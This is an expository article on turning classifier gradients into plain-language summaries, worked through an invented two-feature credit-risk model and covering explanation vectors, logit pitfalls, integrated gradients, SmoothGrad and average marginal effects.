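# Natural-language summaries of classifier decision boundaries from gradient information

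## Predicted probability, its gradient and the decision boundary

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. For example, it might sort e-mails into spam and ordinary mail, or loan applicants into those likely to default and those likely to repay. Most classifiers today learn their rule from past examples, and the rule can combine so many quantities that nobody can work it out by reading the program. People who build, audit or depend on a classifier may still want all or part of its rule in plain words, such as "Predicted risk rises with debt when income is low."

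One way to produce such sentences is to use calculus. Many classifiers output a probability, and for a large family of them one can calculate how fast that probability changes as each input changes. The gradient is the list of these rates. Each rate shows whether the probability goes up or down as the input increases, and how fast, which is roughly the information needed to write a phrase like "rises with debt".

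### Probabilities, thresholds and boundaries

A probabilistic classifier takes a list of numbers describing a case (its features) and returns a probability for each class. With two classes, we need only p(x), the predicted probability that the case x belongs to the class of interest. When that class is something unwanted, such as default or disease, p(x) is the predicted risk.

*Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual of scikit-learn, an open-source machine learning library for Python, distinguishes estimating a probability, such as the chance of rain, from deciding what to do, such as whether to take an umbrella. The program turns the probability p(x) into a label by comparing it with a cut-off, the decision threshold. The library's default for two classes is 0.5, which suits few real uses according to the manual. Physicians looking for tumours would rather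 send some healthy patients for further tests than miss a cancer, so they may want to flag a patient at a probability far below 0.5. In an insurance example from the same manual, the best threshold is around 0.02. Tuning the threshold can change a case's label while its predicted probability stays the same.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which p(x) equals the threshold. With two features it is a line or curve, and with three it is a surface. With more features it cannot be drawn, but the definition is the same. Changing the threshold moves the boundary but does not change p or its gradients. A summary made from gradients therefore primarily describes how the probability changes, and it describes a boundary only once someone has fixed a threshold.

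### A credit model with two features

Take an invented lender whose model uses two features, debt burden (u) and number of open credit lines (v). Both run from −1 to 1 on a standardised scale, where 0 stands for a typical applicant and a negative value means "less than usual". The model computes the risk of default as

p = sigmoid(u(2 + v)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. Its input, here u(2 + v), is the logit. At a threshold of 0.5, the boundary lies where the logit is zero. Since 2 + v never drops below 1 on this scale, the boundary is the line u = 0, and the lender refuses everyone with above-average debt and accepts everyone with less. A more cautious lender might refuse at any risk above 0.2. The boundary then becomes the curve u = −1.386 / (2 + v), and some applicants with below-average debt are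 refused too.

The partial derivative of p with respect to u is the rate at which p changes as u increases while v stays fixed. One can approximate it by taking a small step. For an applicant at u = −1, v = −1 the risk is 0.269. Raising u by 0.1 raises the risk by 0.0201, a rate of 0.201 per unit; raising it by only 0.01 gives a rate of 0.197. The partial derivative is the value on which these rates settle as the step shrinks. For this model the rules of calculus give it directly:

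∂p/∂u = p(1 − p)(2 + v) and ∂p/∂v = p(1 − p)u.

The probability gradient, ∇p, is the pair of partial derivatives of p. Its values for four applicants, one in each corner of the scale, are as follows.

| Applicant (u, v) | In words | Risk p | u entry | v entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | low debt, few credit lines | 0.269 | 0.197 | −0.197 |
| (−1, 1) | low debt, many credit lines | 0.047 | 0.136 | −0.045 |
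| (1, −1) | high debt, few credit lines | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| (1, 1) | high debt, many credit lines | 0.953 | 0.136 | 0.045 |

The u entry is positive everywhere, so more debt always raises the predicted risk. The v entry has the same sign as u, so in this model an extra credit line raises the risk when debt is heavy and lowers it when debt is light. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the v entry is much smaller in magnitude for the two applicants with many credit lines, whose probabilities are close to 0 and 1.

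### The gradient as an explanation

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed to use this gradient as the explanation of a single classification, and named it the explanation vector. For two classes their definition is

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀,

where x₀ is the case to explain and p is the probability that the learned model gives to the positive class. The sign of an entry shows whether the prediction would go up or down if the corresponding feature increased slightly. The absolute value shows how strongly the prediction would respond. Taken together, the entries form an arrow from x₀ in the direction in which the probability climbs fastest; for the applicant at (1, −1) that arrow points towards more debt and more credit lines in equal measure.

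The size of a gradient entry is a rate per unit of its feature. If debt is measured in units half as large, the u entry halves, although the model has not changed. Comparing the sizes of two entries therefore makes sense only when their features share a sensible common scale, as they do in the credit example.

For more than two classes Baehrens and colleagues start from an ideal, the Bayes classifier g*. It works from the true probabilities and picks, for every input, the class with the smallest chance of being wrong. Their explanation vector is then

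ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x) at x = x₀,

with X standing for the features and Y for the true class. In words, it is the gradient of the probability that the case belongs to any class other than the one it received. A positive entry now means that increasing the feature makes the assigned class less likely, so the arrow points away from wherever the case currently sits.

The change of convention is easy to miss and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose the credit model's probabilities replace the true ones, and each applicant receives the more probable class. The applicant at (−1, −1) receives the class "repays", and both definitions give (0.197, −0.197). The applicant at (1, −1) receives the class "defaults", and the two-class definition gives (0.197, 0.197) while the multi-class definition gives (−0.197, −0.197). The two-class definition is more convenient for sentences about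 risk because a plus sign means "risk rises" on both sides of the boundary.

In practice the true probabilities are unknown, so the gradient is computed from a fitted model. Baehrens and colleagues state explicitly that the gradient explains this model, which may or may not have captured the real situation. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a model trained on pneumonia patients that learned to associate asthma with lower risk. Patients with asthma are actually at greater risk, but hospitals had given them more intensive care, which improved their recorded outcomes. A summary saying that predicted risk is lower for patients with asthma would have described the model correctly, but it would have been dangerous to use as medical advice.

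### Why the gradient stands at right angles to the boundary

A decision boundary is a contour line of the predicted probability, the one where the probability equals the threshold. The gradient crosses it at right angles, just as the steepest way up a hill crosses the contour lines on a hiking map.

A tiny step along the boundary, by d₁ in u and d₂ in v, keeps the probability p at the threshold, so p does not change. For a tiny step, the change in p is (∂p/∂u)d₁ + (∂p/∂v)d₂, so this sum must be zero. The sum is the dot product of the gradient and the step, and the dot product of two nonzero vectors is zero exactly when they are perpendicular. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the boundary wherever p is smooth and the gradient is not zero.

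The credit model illustrates that the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. At a threshold of 0.5, the boundary is the line u = 0, and the gradient on that line is (0.25(2 + v), 0), which is perpendicular to it. At a threshold of 0.2, the boundary passes through u = −0.693, v = 0. At that point, the boundary runs in the direction (0.347, 1) and the gradient is (0.320, −0.111). These are also perpendicular, since their dot product, 0.320 × 0.347 − 0.111 × 1, is zero up to rounding.

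Away from the decision boundary, the gradient need not be perpendicular to it. The gradient at any input is perpendicular to the contour of equal probability through that input, and this contour may not run parallel to the boundary. At (1, −1), the gradient is 45 degrees away from the perpendicular to the line u = 0. Ross describes the input gradient as normal (perpendicular) to the decision boundary and as a first-order description of the model near the input. The first-order description holds at every input, but the gradient is certain to be perpendicular to the boundary only when the input lies on it. He also notes that gradients can become too small to be informative far from the boundary.

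Whether the gradient at an input is perpendicular to the nearest part of the decision boundary depends on the model. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) begin with linear classifiers, where the boundary is flat and the gradient is perpendicular to it at every input. They then turn to deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. For these networks, they take the gradient of the score before it is converted into a probability. A ReLU network divides the input space into many cells and is linear within each. If the nearest piece of boundary lies in another cell, the gradient at the input can be perpendicular to the extension of some other piece, in a place where the label does not change.

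Wang and colleagues also prove that if the gradient changes by at most λ for each unit of distance from the input, it differs from the perpendicular at the nearest boundary point by at most λ times the distance to that point. The difference was much smaller in networks that they trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the input. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they measured a difference of 8.48 between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point they could find for a standard network, and 0.41 for one of the networks trained this way. For an ordinary deep network, then, a sentence about the gradient at an input describes the model near that input, but whether it also describes the nearest boundary must be checked separately.

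### Rising here, rising on average, changing the decision

"More credit lines mean more risk" could express at least three claims about the credit model, and even in a model this small, one can be true while another is false.

The claim may be about one applicant. It is then true for the applicant at (1, −1), where the v entry of the gradient is 0.197, but false for the applicant at (−1, −1), where that entry is −0.197.

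A summary may describe applicants in general. The mean of the four v entries is zero, so on average more credit lines have no effect, although they do affect the prediction for each of the four applicants. The average is more representative for debt burden, since the mean u entry is about 0.17 and every applicant's u entry is fairly close to it. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate the same difference between average and individual effects with a model that classifies points as inside or outside a triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole data set, but along two of the triangle's sides the prediction depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both contribute only on the third side and at the corners.

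Or it may be a claim about the lender's decision, and here the gradient can badly mislead. At (1, −1) the two entries of the gradient are equal, at 0.197 each. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 the boundary depends on debt alone, so this applicant could be accepted by lowering debt far enough, but not by changing the number of credit lines. Under the stricter threshold of 0.2, the lender refuses the applicant at (−1, −1), whose risk is 0.269. Opening enough credit lines to bring v above −0.61 would reverse that decision. Whether v matters to the outcome therefore depends on the threshold, which the gradient does not reflect.

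Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, make this argument for SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that query a model on altered inputs and give each feature an importance weight. They show that a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the decision, and that a feature that affects the decision may have had little impact on the prediction. If annual income and loan amount have the largest weights in a refusal, the applicant still does not know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would not be enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer a counterfactual explanation, which is a set of inputs such that changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not. For the applicant at (1, 1), with a threshold of 0.5, debt burden is such a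 set by itself, and credit lines never belong to one. Real decisions can also depend on things other than p. For example, a lender may accept a risky applicant if the interest rate is high enough.

Readers confuse these claims. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw SHAP values for one applicant, a smallest set of changes that would improve the result, and curves showing how the applicant's score changed as one feature varied. They generally understood which features had raised or lowered the score. But four also used the sign and size of a feature's contribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed, and three took the signs as advice on what the applicant should do. All nine assumed that the curves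 would have the same slopes for other people.

The credit model illustrates the mistake about contributions. Having little debt lowers an applicant's risk, so debt contributes negatively, but taking on more debt would raise the risk. A gradient entry describes the effect of a small change, which a SHAP value does not, so gradients avoid that misreading. People can still wrongly apply one applicant's slopes to another, however. Nine interviews show that these errors happen but give little evidence of how often. In a larger online study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 participants on four kinds of explanation. They found that people drew the most unsupported conclusions from the two that were easiest to understand, feature importance and pictures of the decision surface. Those who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. Short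 sentences in plain English are also meant to be easy to understand, so they probably carry the same risk, and a careful summary has to state which of the claims it is making.

### From gradient to sentence

Producing a sentence about a trained classifier takes five steps. Few published systems carry out all five, and most of the evidence comes from methods that cover one or two. A program first computes the gradient at each input, which took two formulas in the credit model and requires more care in a large network. It then combines the gradients, as Baehrens and colleagues did for a model that predicts which chemicals cause mutations. Across the four applicants, the u entry is always positive, while the v entry is positive half the time and has a mean of zero.

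Large positive and negative gradient entries that average to zero are a sign that one statement will not describe every applicant, so the next step is to divide the inputs into regions where the direction of the effect stays the same. Here the dividing line is u = 0. The summary can then be written: "Predicted risk rises with debt burden. More open credit lines raise it for applicants with above-average debt and lower it for applicants with below-average debt." To check the summary, one can increase v slightly for applicants whose data was not used to write it and count how often the predicted risk changes as described. A separate check is to show readers the summary and record what they conclude from it.

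## Computing a usable gradient at one input

The first step in computing a gradient is to choose which of the classifier's outputs to differentiate. A program then computes the derivatives exactly or estimates them, depending on the type of classifier. Even an exact gradient can mislead, because it may be close to zero for a feature that matters or change erratically between nearly identical inputs.

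### Probability, log-probability or logit

The credit model computes a logit, z = u(2 + v), and the sigmoid function turns it into the predicted probability p. A program can differentiate z, p, or the logarithm of p, which many training procedures use. With respect to debt burden u, the derivatives are

∂z/∂u = 2 + v, ∂(log p)/∂u = (1 − p)(2 + v) and ∂p/∂u = p(1 − p)(2 + v).

| Applicant (u, v) | Risk p | Effect of u on the logit | On the log-probability | On the probability |
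|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0.269 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.047 | 3 | 2.858 | 0.136 |
| (1, −1) | 0.731 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| (1, 1) | 0.953 | 3 | 0.142 | 0.136 |

Of the two applicants with low debt, the one with many credit lines has a logit that is three times as sensitive to debt. But debt has a smaller effect on that applicant's probability, because the risk is already close to 0, where the sigmoid curve is nearly flat. The statement "Debt matters more for applicants with many credit lines" is therefore true only of the logit.

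In a model with a single logit, like this one, z, log p and p rise and fall together, so their derivatives have the same sign. A sentence about direction is therefore the same whichever of the three the program differentiates. A sentence that compares sizes has to name the output, and readers who see the word "risk" will expect the probability.

Ross plotted gradients for small networks trained on two-dimensional data. The probability gradients were sharpest near the decision boundaries, while the log-probability gradients were more consistent within each class's region. When he trained networks to ignore features marked as irrelevant, he used log-probabilities summed over the classes because this worked best in practice. The gradient of that sum can be used in a penalty, which squares it, but not to describe direction in a summary. With two classes, it equals (1 − 2p)∇z, which is zero at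 p = 0.5 and changes sign there.

Networks with several classes produce one logit per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. A class's probability can therefore fall while its logit rises, if the other logits rise faster.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the gradient of a single logit can be made to look like anything without changing how the model classifies. Adding any function g(x) to all the logits changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves the softmax probabilities the same, because the extra factor cancels in the division.

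Suppose the lender's credit model is a network with two logits, u(2 + v) for "defaults" and 0 for "repays", which gives the same risks as before. Adding −5u to both logits changes no probability, but the logit for "defaults" becomes u(v − 3). Its derivative with respect to debt is v − 3, which is negative for every applicant, so a summary based on this logit would wrongly state that debt makes default less likely for every applicant. The difference between the two logits is still u(2 + v). This difference is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient is safe to use.

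*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could, without any tampering, produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients.

In practice, the logit gradients of ordinary networks tend to look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because the logits also contain an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like. When they trained image classifiers to make this model match the data better, the gradients became more informative, and a worse match made them less informative. If they are right, the gradient of a single logit partly describes what is typical of a class, which is different from what separates it from the others.

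Logits have advantages for other purposes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods located the relevant parts of an image better when they explained logits rather than probabilities, although results varied considerably between the two. According to the same paper, attribution methods often leave unclear which output they explain. However, a sentence about rising or falling risk requires the correct sign, even though locating relevant pixels does not. The probability is the natural choice for such sentences, with the log-odds as a supplement where the probability is nearly flat.

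### Obtaining the derivatives

The standard tool for neural networks is automatic differentiation, which records the elementary operations from the inputs to the output, then goes through them backwards and multiplies their derivatives according to the chain rule. The credit model has three operations: w = 2 + v, z = uw and p = sigmoid(z). For the applicant at (−1, −1), they give w = 1, z = −1 and p = 0.269. The backward pass starts with the derivative of p with respect to z, which is p(1 − p) = 0.197. Multiplying it by w = 1 gives the gradient's u entry, 0.197, and multiplying it by u = −1 gives the v entry, −0.197.

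One backward pass gives the entire gradient, however many features there are, and takes roughly as much computation as a few predictions. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, but differentiates with respect to the network's weights instead of its input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, emphasise that the gradient does not depend on how the function is implemented. Two networks that return the same probability for every input have the same probability gradients, even if their logits differ, as in the example above.

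Without access to the model's code, one can estimate a derivative from small steps, as in the credit example. Those steps were forward differences, from x to x plus a small increase h. A central difference takes a step in each direction:

∂p/∂xⱼ ≈ [p(xⱼ + h) − p(xⱼ − h)] / 2h,

with the other features held fixed. The central version is usually more accurate. For an applicant at u = −0.5, v = −1, the exact u entry is 0.2350. With h = 0.1, the forward difference gives 0.2377 and the central difference 0.2348. Both methods need at least one extra prediction per feature, which is cheap for a loan application and expensive for a photograph.

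Step size becomes important for tree ensembles such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by questions like "Is debt burden above 0.35?" The prediction stays constant until a feature crosses one of these cut-offs, and then it jumps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no information about direction.

A single tree might assign a risk of 0.2 below that cut-off and 0.6 above it. For an applicant at u = 0.3, a step of 0.01 leaves the risk unchanged, but a step of 0.1 raises it by 0.4. Dividing that increase by the step gives a rate of 4 per unit, which is absurd for a risk that cannot exceed 1. It makes more sense to report the difference itself: "An increase of 0.1 in debt burden raises this applicant's predicted risk by 40 percentage points."

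Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend undivided differences of this kind, which they call forward marginal effects, for non-linear models in general. They object to derivatives because people read them as the effect of a one-unit change, while the curve may bend well within that unit. However, differences hide the shape of the curve between the two points, and a long step is more likely to end at a combination of values absent from the training data.

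### Classifiers that return only a label

Some classifiers provide no probability to differentiate. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, computes a score from the similarity between a case and the training cases, and assigns a class by the score's sign. Baehrens and colleagues show that differentiating this score instead can fail. With a common choice of similarity measure, the score drops back towards zero outside the clusters of training data. For a case on the far side of the positive cluster, moving further away from the negative class lowers the score, so the gradient points in the wrong direction. Fitting a sigmoid function to the scores, a well-known way to turn them into probabilities, does not solve this problem, because an increasing function of the score has a gradient in the same direction.

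Baehrens and colleagues instead imitate the classifier with a method called Parzen windows. They take training cases x₁, …, xₙ and label each one with the class that the classifier g assigns to it. The estimated probability of class c at x is then the share of nearby cases with that label, where closer cases count for more:

p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over the cases with g(xᵢ) = c, divided by Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all cases,

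where k(d) = exp(−|d|² / 2σ²). The width σ determines how quickly a case loses influence with distance. Their formula for the gradient simplifies to

∇p̂ = p̂(1 − p̂)(m₁ − m₀) / σ²,

where m₁ is the average of the cases labelled c, weighted by k, and m₀ is the corresponding average of all other cases. The arrow runs from the local centre of the other classes towards the local centre of class c.

The width σ is chosen to minimize the number of test cases on which the imitation and the original disagree. For an SVM that told handwritten twos from eights, the two disagreed on only 2% of the test images. For a classifier of iris flowers, the arrows from two species pointed towards a third from opposite sides, because one species had smaller petals than the third and the other had larger ones.

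An imitation that matches the classifier's labels can still have the wrong gradients. In a two-dimensional test, the width σ that best matched the SVM's labels produced zero gradients inside the class regions. Baehrens and colleagues found a larger width more useful because its gradients pointed to the nearest border, but when they increased the width too far, some gradients pointed in the wrong direction. The size of a gradient also depends on σ and on the layout of the data, and two classifiers that agree on every label receive identical explanations even if their internal scores differ. The summary should therefore state that it describes an imitation, report how often the imitation agrees with the original, and avoid statements about the size of effects.

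Even when a classifier outputs a genuine probability, its gradient can mislead at the edge of the data. Gaussian process classifiers, which Baehrens and colleagues used for their chemical data, return a probability of 0.5 far from all training cases. At the edge of a region with low predicted probability, the gradient can therefore point away from the data. The gradient's entries there are tiny, so ignoring very small gradients avoids most of these false directions.

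### Units and categories

Most programs standardise features before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each gradient entry then gives the change per standard deviation, which few readers can picture. Dividing the entry by the standard deviation converts it to the change per original unit. If one unit of u stands for €10,000 of debt, an entry of 0.197 means that the risk rises by about 2 percentage points for each additional €1,000.

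Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe the same trade-off for linear models. Features with large values can obscure those with small ones. Standardisation makes their scales comparable, but it may also change a feature's unit and therefore its meaning. A program can rank features on the standardised scale and still write its sentences in the original units.

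A categorical feature needs a difference in predictions instead of a derivative. Suppose h is 1 for applicants who have defaulted before and 0 for everyone else, with no values in between, and a model computes risk as sigmoid(6h − 3). At h = 0 the derivative is 0.27, but changing h from 0 to 1 raises the risk from 0.047 to 0.953, more than three times the increase implied by the derivative. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to set the feature to a reference category, switch it to another and record the change in the prediction. A feature with k categories gives k − 1 such differences for each case, and each can be reported in a sentence such as "Predicted risk is higher for tenants than for homeowners, other things being equal."

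Counts fall somewhere in between. Baehrens and colleagues represented each chemical compound by how often each of 142 molecular substructures occurred in it, and nobody can add a tenth of a substructure. The derivative may still get the direction right, but the change in the classifier's output when one whole substructure is added or removed would be closer to what a chemist can do. Pixels and words pose a further difficulty, because a single gradient entry rarely corresponds to anything a reader could name.

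### When the gradient is flat

A feature may have determined a prediction and still have a gradient entry of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called saturation. Taking the gradient of the log-odds avoids saturation from the final sigmoid, but a network can also saturate internally, as this small function does.

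Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, a reference input, to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If F was steep anywhere along the line, the sum includes that part. The attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

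With the typical applicant (0, 0) as the baseline, the attributions for the applicant at (1, 1) are 0.390 for debt burden and 0.062 for credit lines. They sum to the rise in risk from 0.5 to 0.953, up to rounding. Debt burden contributed about six times as much as credit lines to the difference in risk between this applicant and the typical one, although its gradient entry is only about three times as large (0.136 versus 0.045).

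Like SHAP values, integrated gradients have signs that describe each feature's contribution relative to the baseline, not the effect of changing the feature. The applicant at (−1, −1) receives −0.336 for debt burden and 0.105 for credit lines, while the gradient, (0.197, −0.197), has the opposite signs. Integrated gradients therefore support sentences like "Low debt reduced this applicant's predicted risk compared with a typical applicant", but "rises with debt" requires the gradient. A program that confuses the two will get the direction wrong for every feature whose value is below the baseline and whose effect keeps the same sign along the line from the baseline to the input.

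In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If the attributions do not add up to the difference in output, as completeness requires, the program should use more points.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that gives a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows how much can depend on this choice by comparing two networks that classify handwritten digits identically, one reading pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their raw gradients are the same, but their integrated gradients with a baseline of zero differ because zero means black in one encoding and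 white in the other. Using a black image as the baseline for both removes the difference. Standardising a table also shifts its values, so a baseline of zero that might have meant an applicant with no debt then means the average applicant.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients were in certain respects the only method to satisfy a list of reasonable requirements. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new uniqueness results under different requirements. Reasonable methods can still disagree. For example, when the function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole increase to x₁, while the averaging behind SHAP splits it equally between x₁ and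 x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

A gradient can also vanish because the probability has reached a peak. Baehrens and colleagues describe a class whose cases lie between two clusters of another class, so that moving left or right from the middle makes the assigned class less likely. They suggest using second derivatives there, which identify the axis along which the probability changes most but not a direction along it. The summary should then read "The probability falls if this feature either rises or falls", but a program that uses only the gradient's signs would never produce that sentence.

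### When the gradient is noisy

Large networks often have the opposite problem, with gradients that are far from zero but unstable. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Ordinary training doesn't force derivatives to vary smoothly, and in ReLU networks they can jump from one value to another.

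SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at x with an average over random neighbours:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1, …, n,

where M is the gradient and each εₖ is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. Baehrens and colleagues had already proposed something similar, averaging the gradients in a small box around each case, because a single outlier in the training data distorts nearby gradients even more than it distorts the predictions.

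The original SmoothGrad paper supports the method with visual evidence. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged that smoothing gave more coherent pictures than plain or integrated gradients. They acknowledge that they had no ground truth, and that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed picture may accurately show what the network uses. For photographs, they also preferred to drop the signs of the gradients, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign. These results therefore do not show that the signs of smoothed gradients are reliable, and a summary needs those signs to state the direction of a feature's effect.

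Smoothing can introduce errors. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.62% of the noise that remains after smoothing to samples outside the valid range of inputs. In the credit model, such a sample might be an applicant with a negative number of credit lines. Smoothing also does nothing for tree ensembles, because the average of many zero gradients is still zero. Where smoothing does help, the summary sentence should refer to applicants similar to this one, and the analyst should set the required degree of similarity before looking at the result.

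### Explaining a rise in risk over time

Sometimes the reader wants to know why a prediction has changed. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (2023) describes a system that sends a red alert when a patient's predicted risk of death is high or has risen sharply since the previous day. Its SHAP plots explain each day's probability, so a long-standing condition can dominate the plot even if something else triggered the alert.

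Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, adapted integrated gradients to explain why a patient's predicted risk rose. Their baseline is the patient's own record, with every measurement taken since the doctor's last visit replaced by the last value from before the visit. If a patient's temperature was 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9 °F at hourly intervals from noon, and the doctor came at 1:30 pm, the baseline is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference between the current risk and the risk the model would have predicted if the measurements had not changed since the visit. The method also handles saturation. At 102 °F, a slightly higher temperature may hardly change the predicted risk, but the integration path from an earlier 98 °F crosses the fever threshold, where the model may respond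 strongly.

The data came from more than 50,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, a database of anonymised patient records. An alert went off if the predicted risk of dying in hospital was at least 0.2 and had risen by at least half since 12 hours after admission. For each alert, every method selected three recent laboratory results or vital signs. An intensive care doctor and two medical students together rated 40 alerts, judging whether each selected result indicated that the patient had got worse. A second test, on acute kidney injury, needed no raters because the correct answers followed from the definition of the condition. The table gives the share of selected results that were correct.

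| Method | Risk of death, top three results (95% interval) | Kidney injury, top result |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |
| Plain gradients, recent results only | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention weights, recent results only | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Step-by-step changes in risk | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Odds ratios, recent results only | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
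| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |

Attention weights are numbers some networks compute to set how much each input counts, and odds ratios compare how common a range of values is among patients who died and among survivors. Plain gradients did well on kidney injury but little better than chance on the risk of death. Temporal integrated gradients came first in both tests, but their lead over odds ratios was well within the margin of error.

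The methods differed, for example, on one patient with suspected sepsis whose risk had risen from 62.3% to 86.2%. Odds ratios picked out a high temperature, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, and the rater rejected the oxygen level. Temporal integrated gradients picked out low urine output and two blood pressure readings that were only somewhat low but had dropped from normal values, and the raters accepted all three.

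These ratings measure whether clinicians found the selected results medically convincing, not whether the results drove the alert. Hardt and colleagues used a separate model to generate the alerts, and warn that the explanations may not be faithful to it. A faithful explanation could also have scored badly. For example, their risk model associated a normal lung volume of 500 ml with high risk, because hospitals measure lung volume only in patients on ventilators and often set the machine to 500 ml in the more serious cases.

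## Combining gradients across many inputs

A gradient describes the credit model only near one input, so a program has to combine many gradients into a few numbers to describe how the model treats applicants in general. Each way of combining them supports a different kind of sentence. The simplest is to average them, which works well only when the gradients roughly agree.

### The average marginal effect

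Economists call the derivative of a prediction with respect to one feature a marginal effect. The average marginal effect of feature j over the inputs x₁, …, xₙ is

AMEⱼ = (1/n) Σ ∂p(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ.

For the four applicants in the credit model, the average marginal effect of debt burden is 0.166. If every applicant's debt burden rises by the same small amount, the group's average predicted risk rises by 0.166 times that amount, so an increase of 0.1 adds about 1.7 percentage points. The matching summary sentence is "If all applicants had slightly more debt, the average predicted risk would be higher."

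An average marginal effect depends on the group as well as on the model. Over the four applicants, the average for credit lines is zero. If three quarters of the lender's applicants had high debt instead of half, the average would be 0.060, and a program would report that, on average, risk rises with credit lines. A summary based on averages therefore has to specify the group, and it can go out of date when the group changes, even if nobody retrains the model.

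Averaging the gradients is different from taking the gradient at the average input. Scholbeck and colleagues describe the second quantity, the marginal effect at means, as the reverse of the first. The average of the four applicants is (0, 0), where the risk is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 0). The effect of debt there is three times the average marginal effect, because the sigmoid curve is steepest at that point and none of the four real applicants is near it. An average input may also be impossible. If half the applicants are tenants and half are homeowners, nobody has the average housing status. An analyst can also choose a typical case by hand and report the effect for that case, but the sentence then applies only to similar applicants.

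Tree ensembles have derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so Scholbeck and colleagues average the change in the prediction after a fixed-size step. The spread of these changes indicates what fraction of the cases crossed one of the trees' cut-offs. Scholbeck and colleagues also suggest excluding cases outside the range of the training data, where the model's behaviour is unreliable.

### Where the average derivative comes from

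Econometricians were interested in average derivatives before anyone used them to explain machine learning models. Stoker (1984), in *Consistent Estimation of Scaled Coefficients*, considered an outcome y whose expected value depends on the features only through one weighted sum:

E(y | x) = F(a + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ).

Logistic regression has this form, with the sigmoid function as F, and so does probit regression, with the cumulative normal distribution as F. Economists often wanted to know the weights β but had no good reason to choose one F over another. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to xⱼ is F′βⱼ, where F′ is the slope of F at that input. F′ varies from case to case but is the same for all features of one case, so the average derivatives are γβ₁, …, γβₘ, where γ is the average of F′. Dividing one average derivative by another gives the ratio of two weights, whatever F is.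 Härdle and Stoker, in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, point out that these ratios are often what is needed in practice, since they measure how strongly the features influence the outcome relative to each other.

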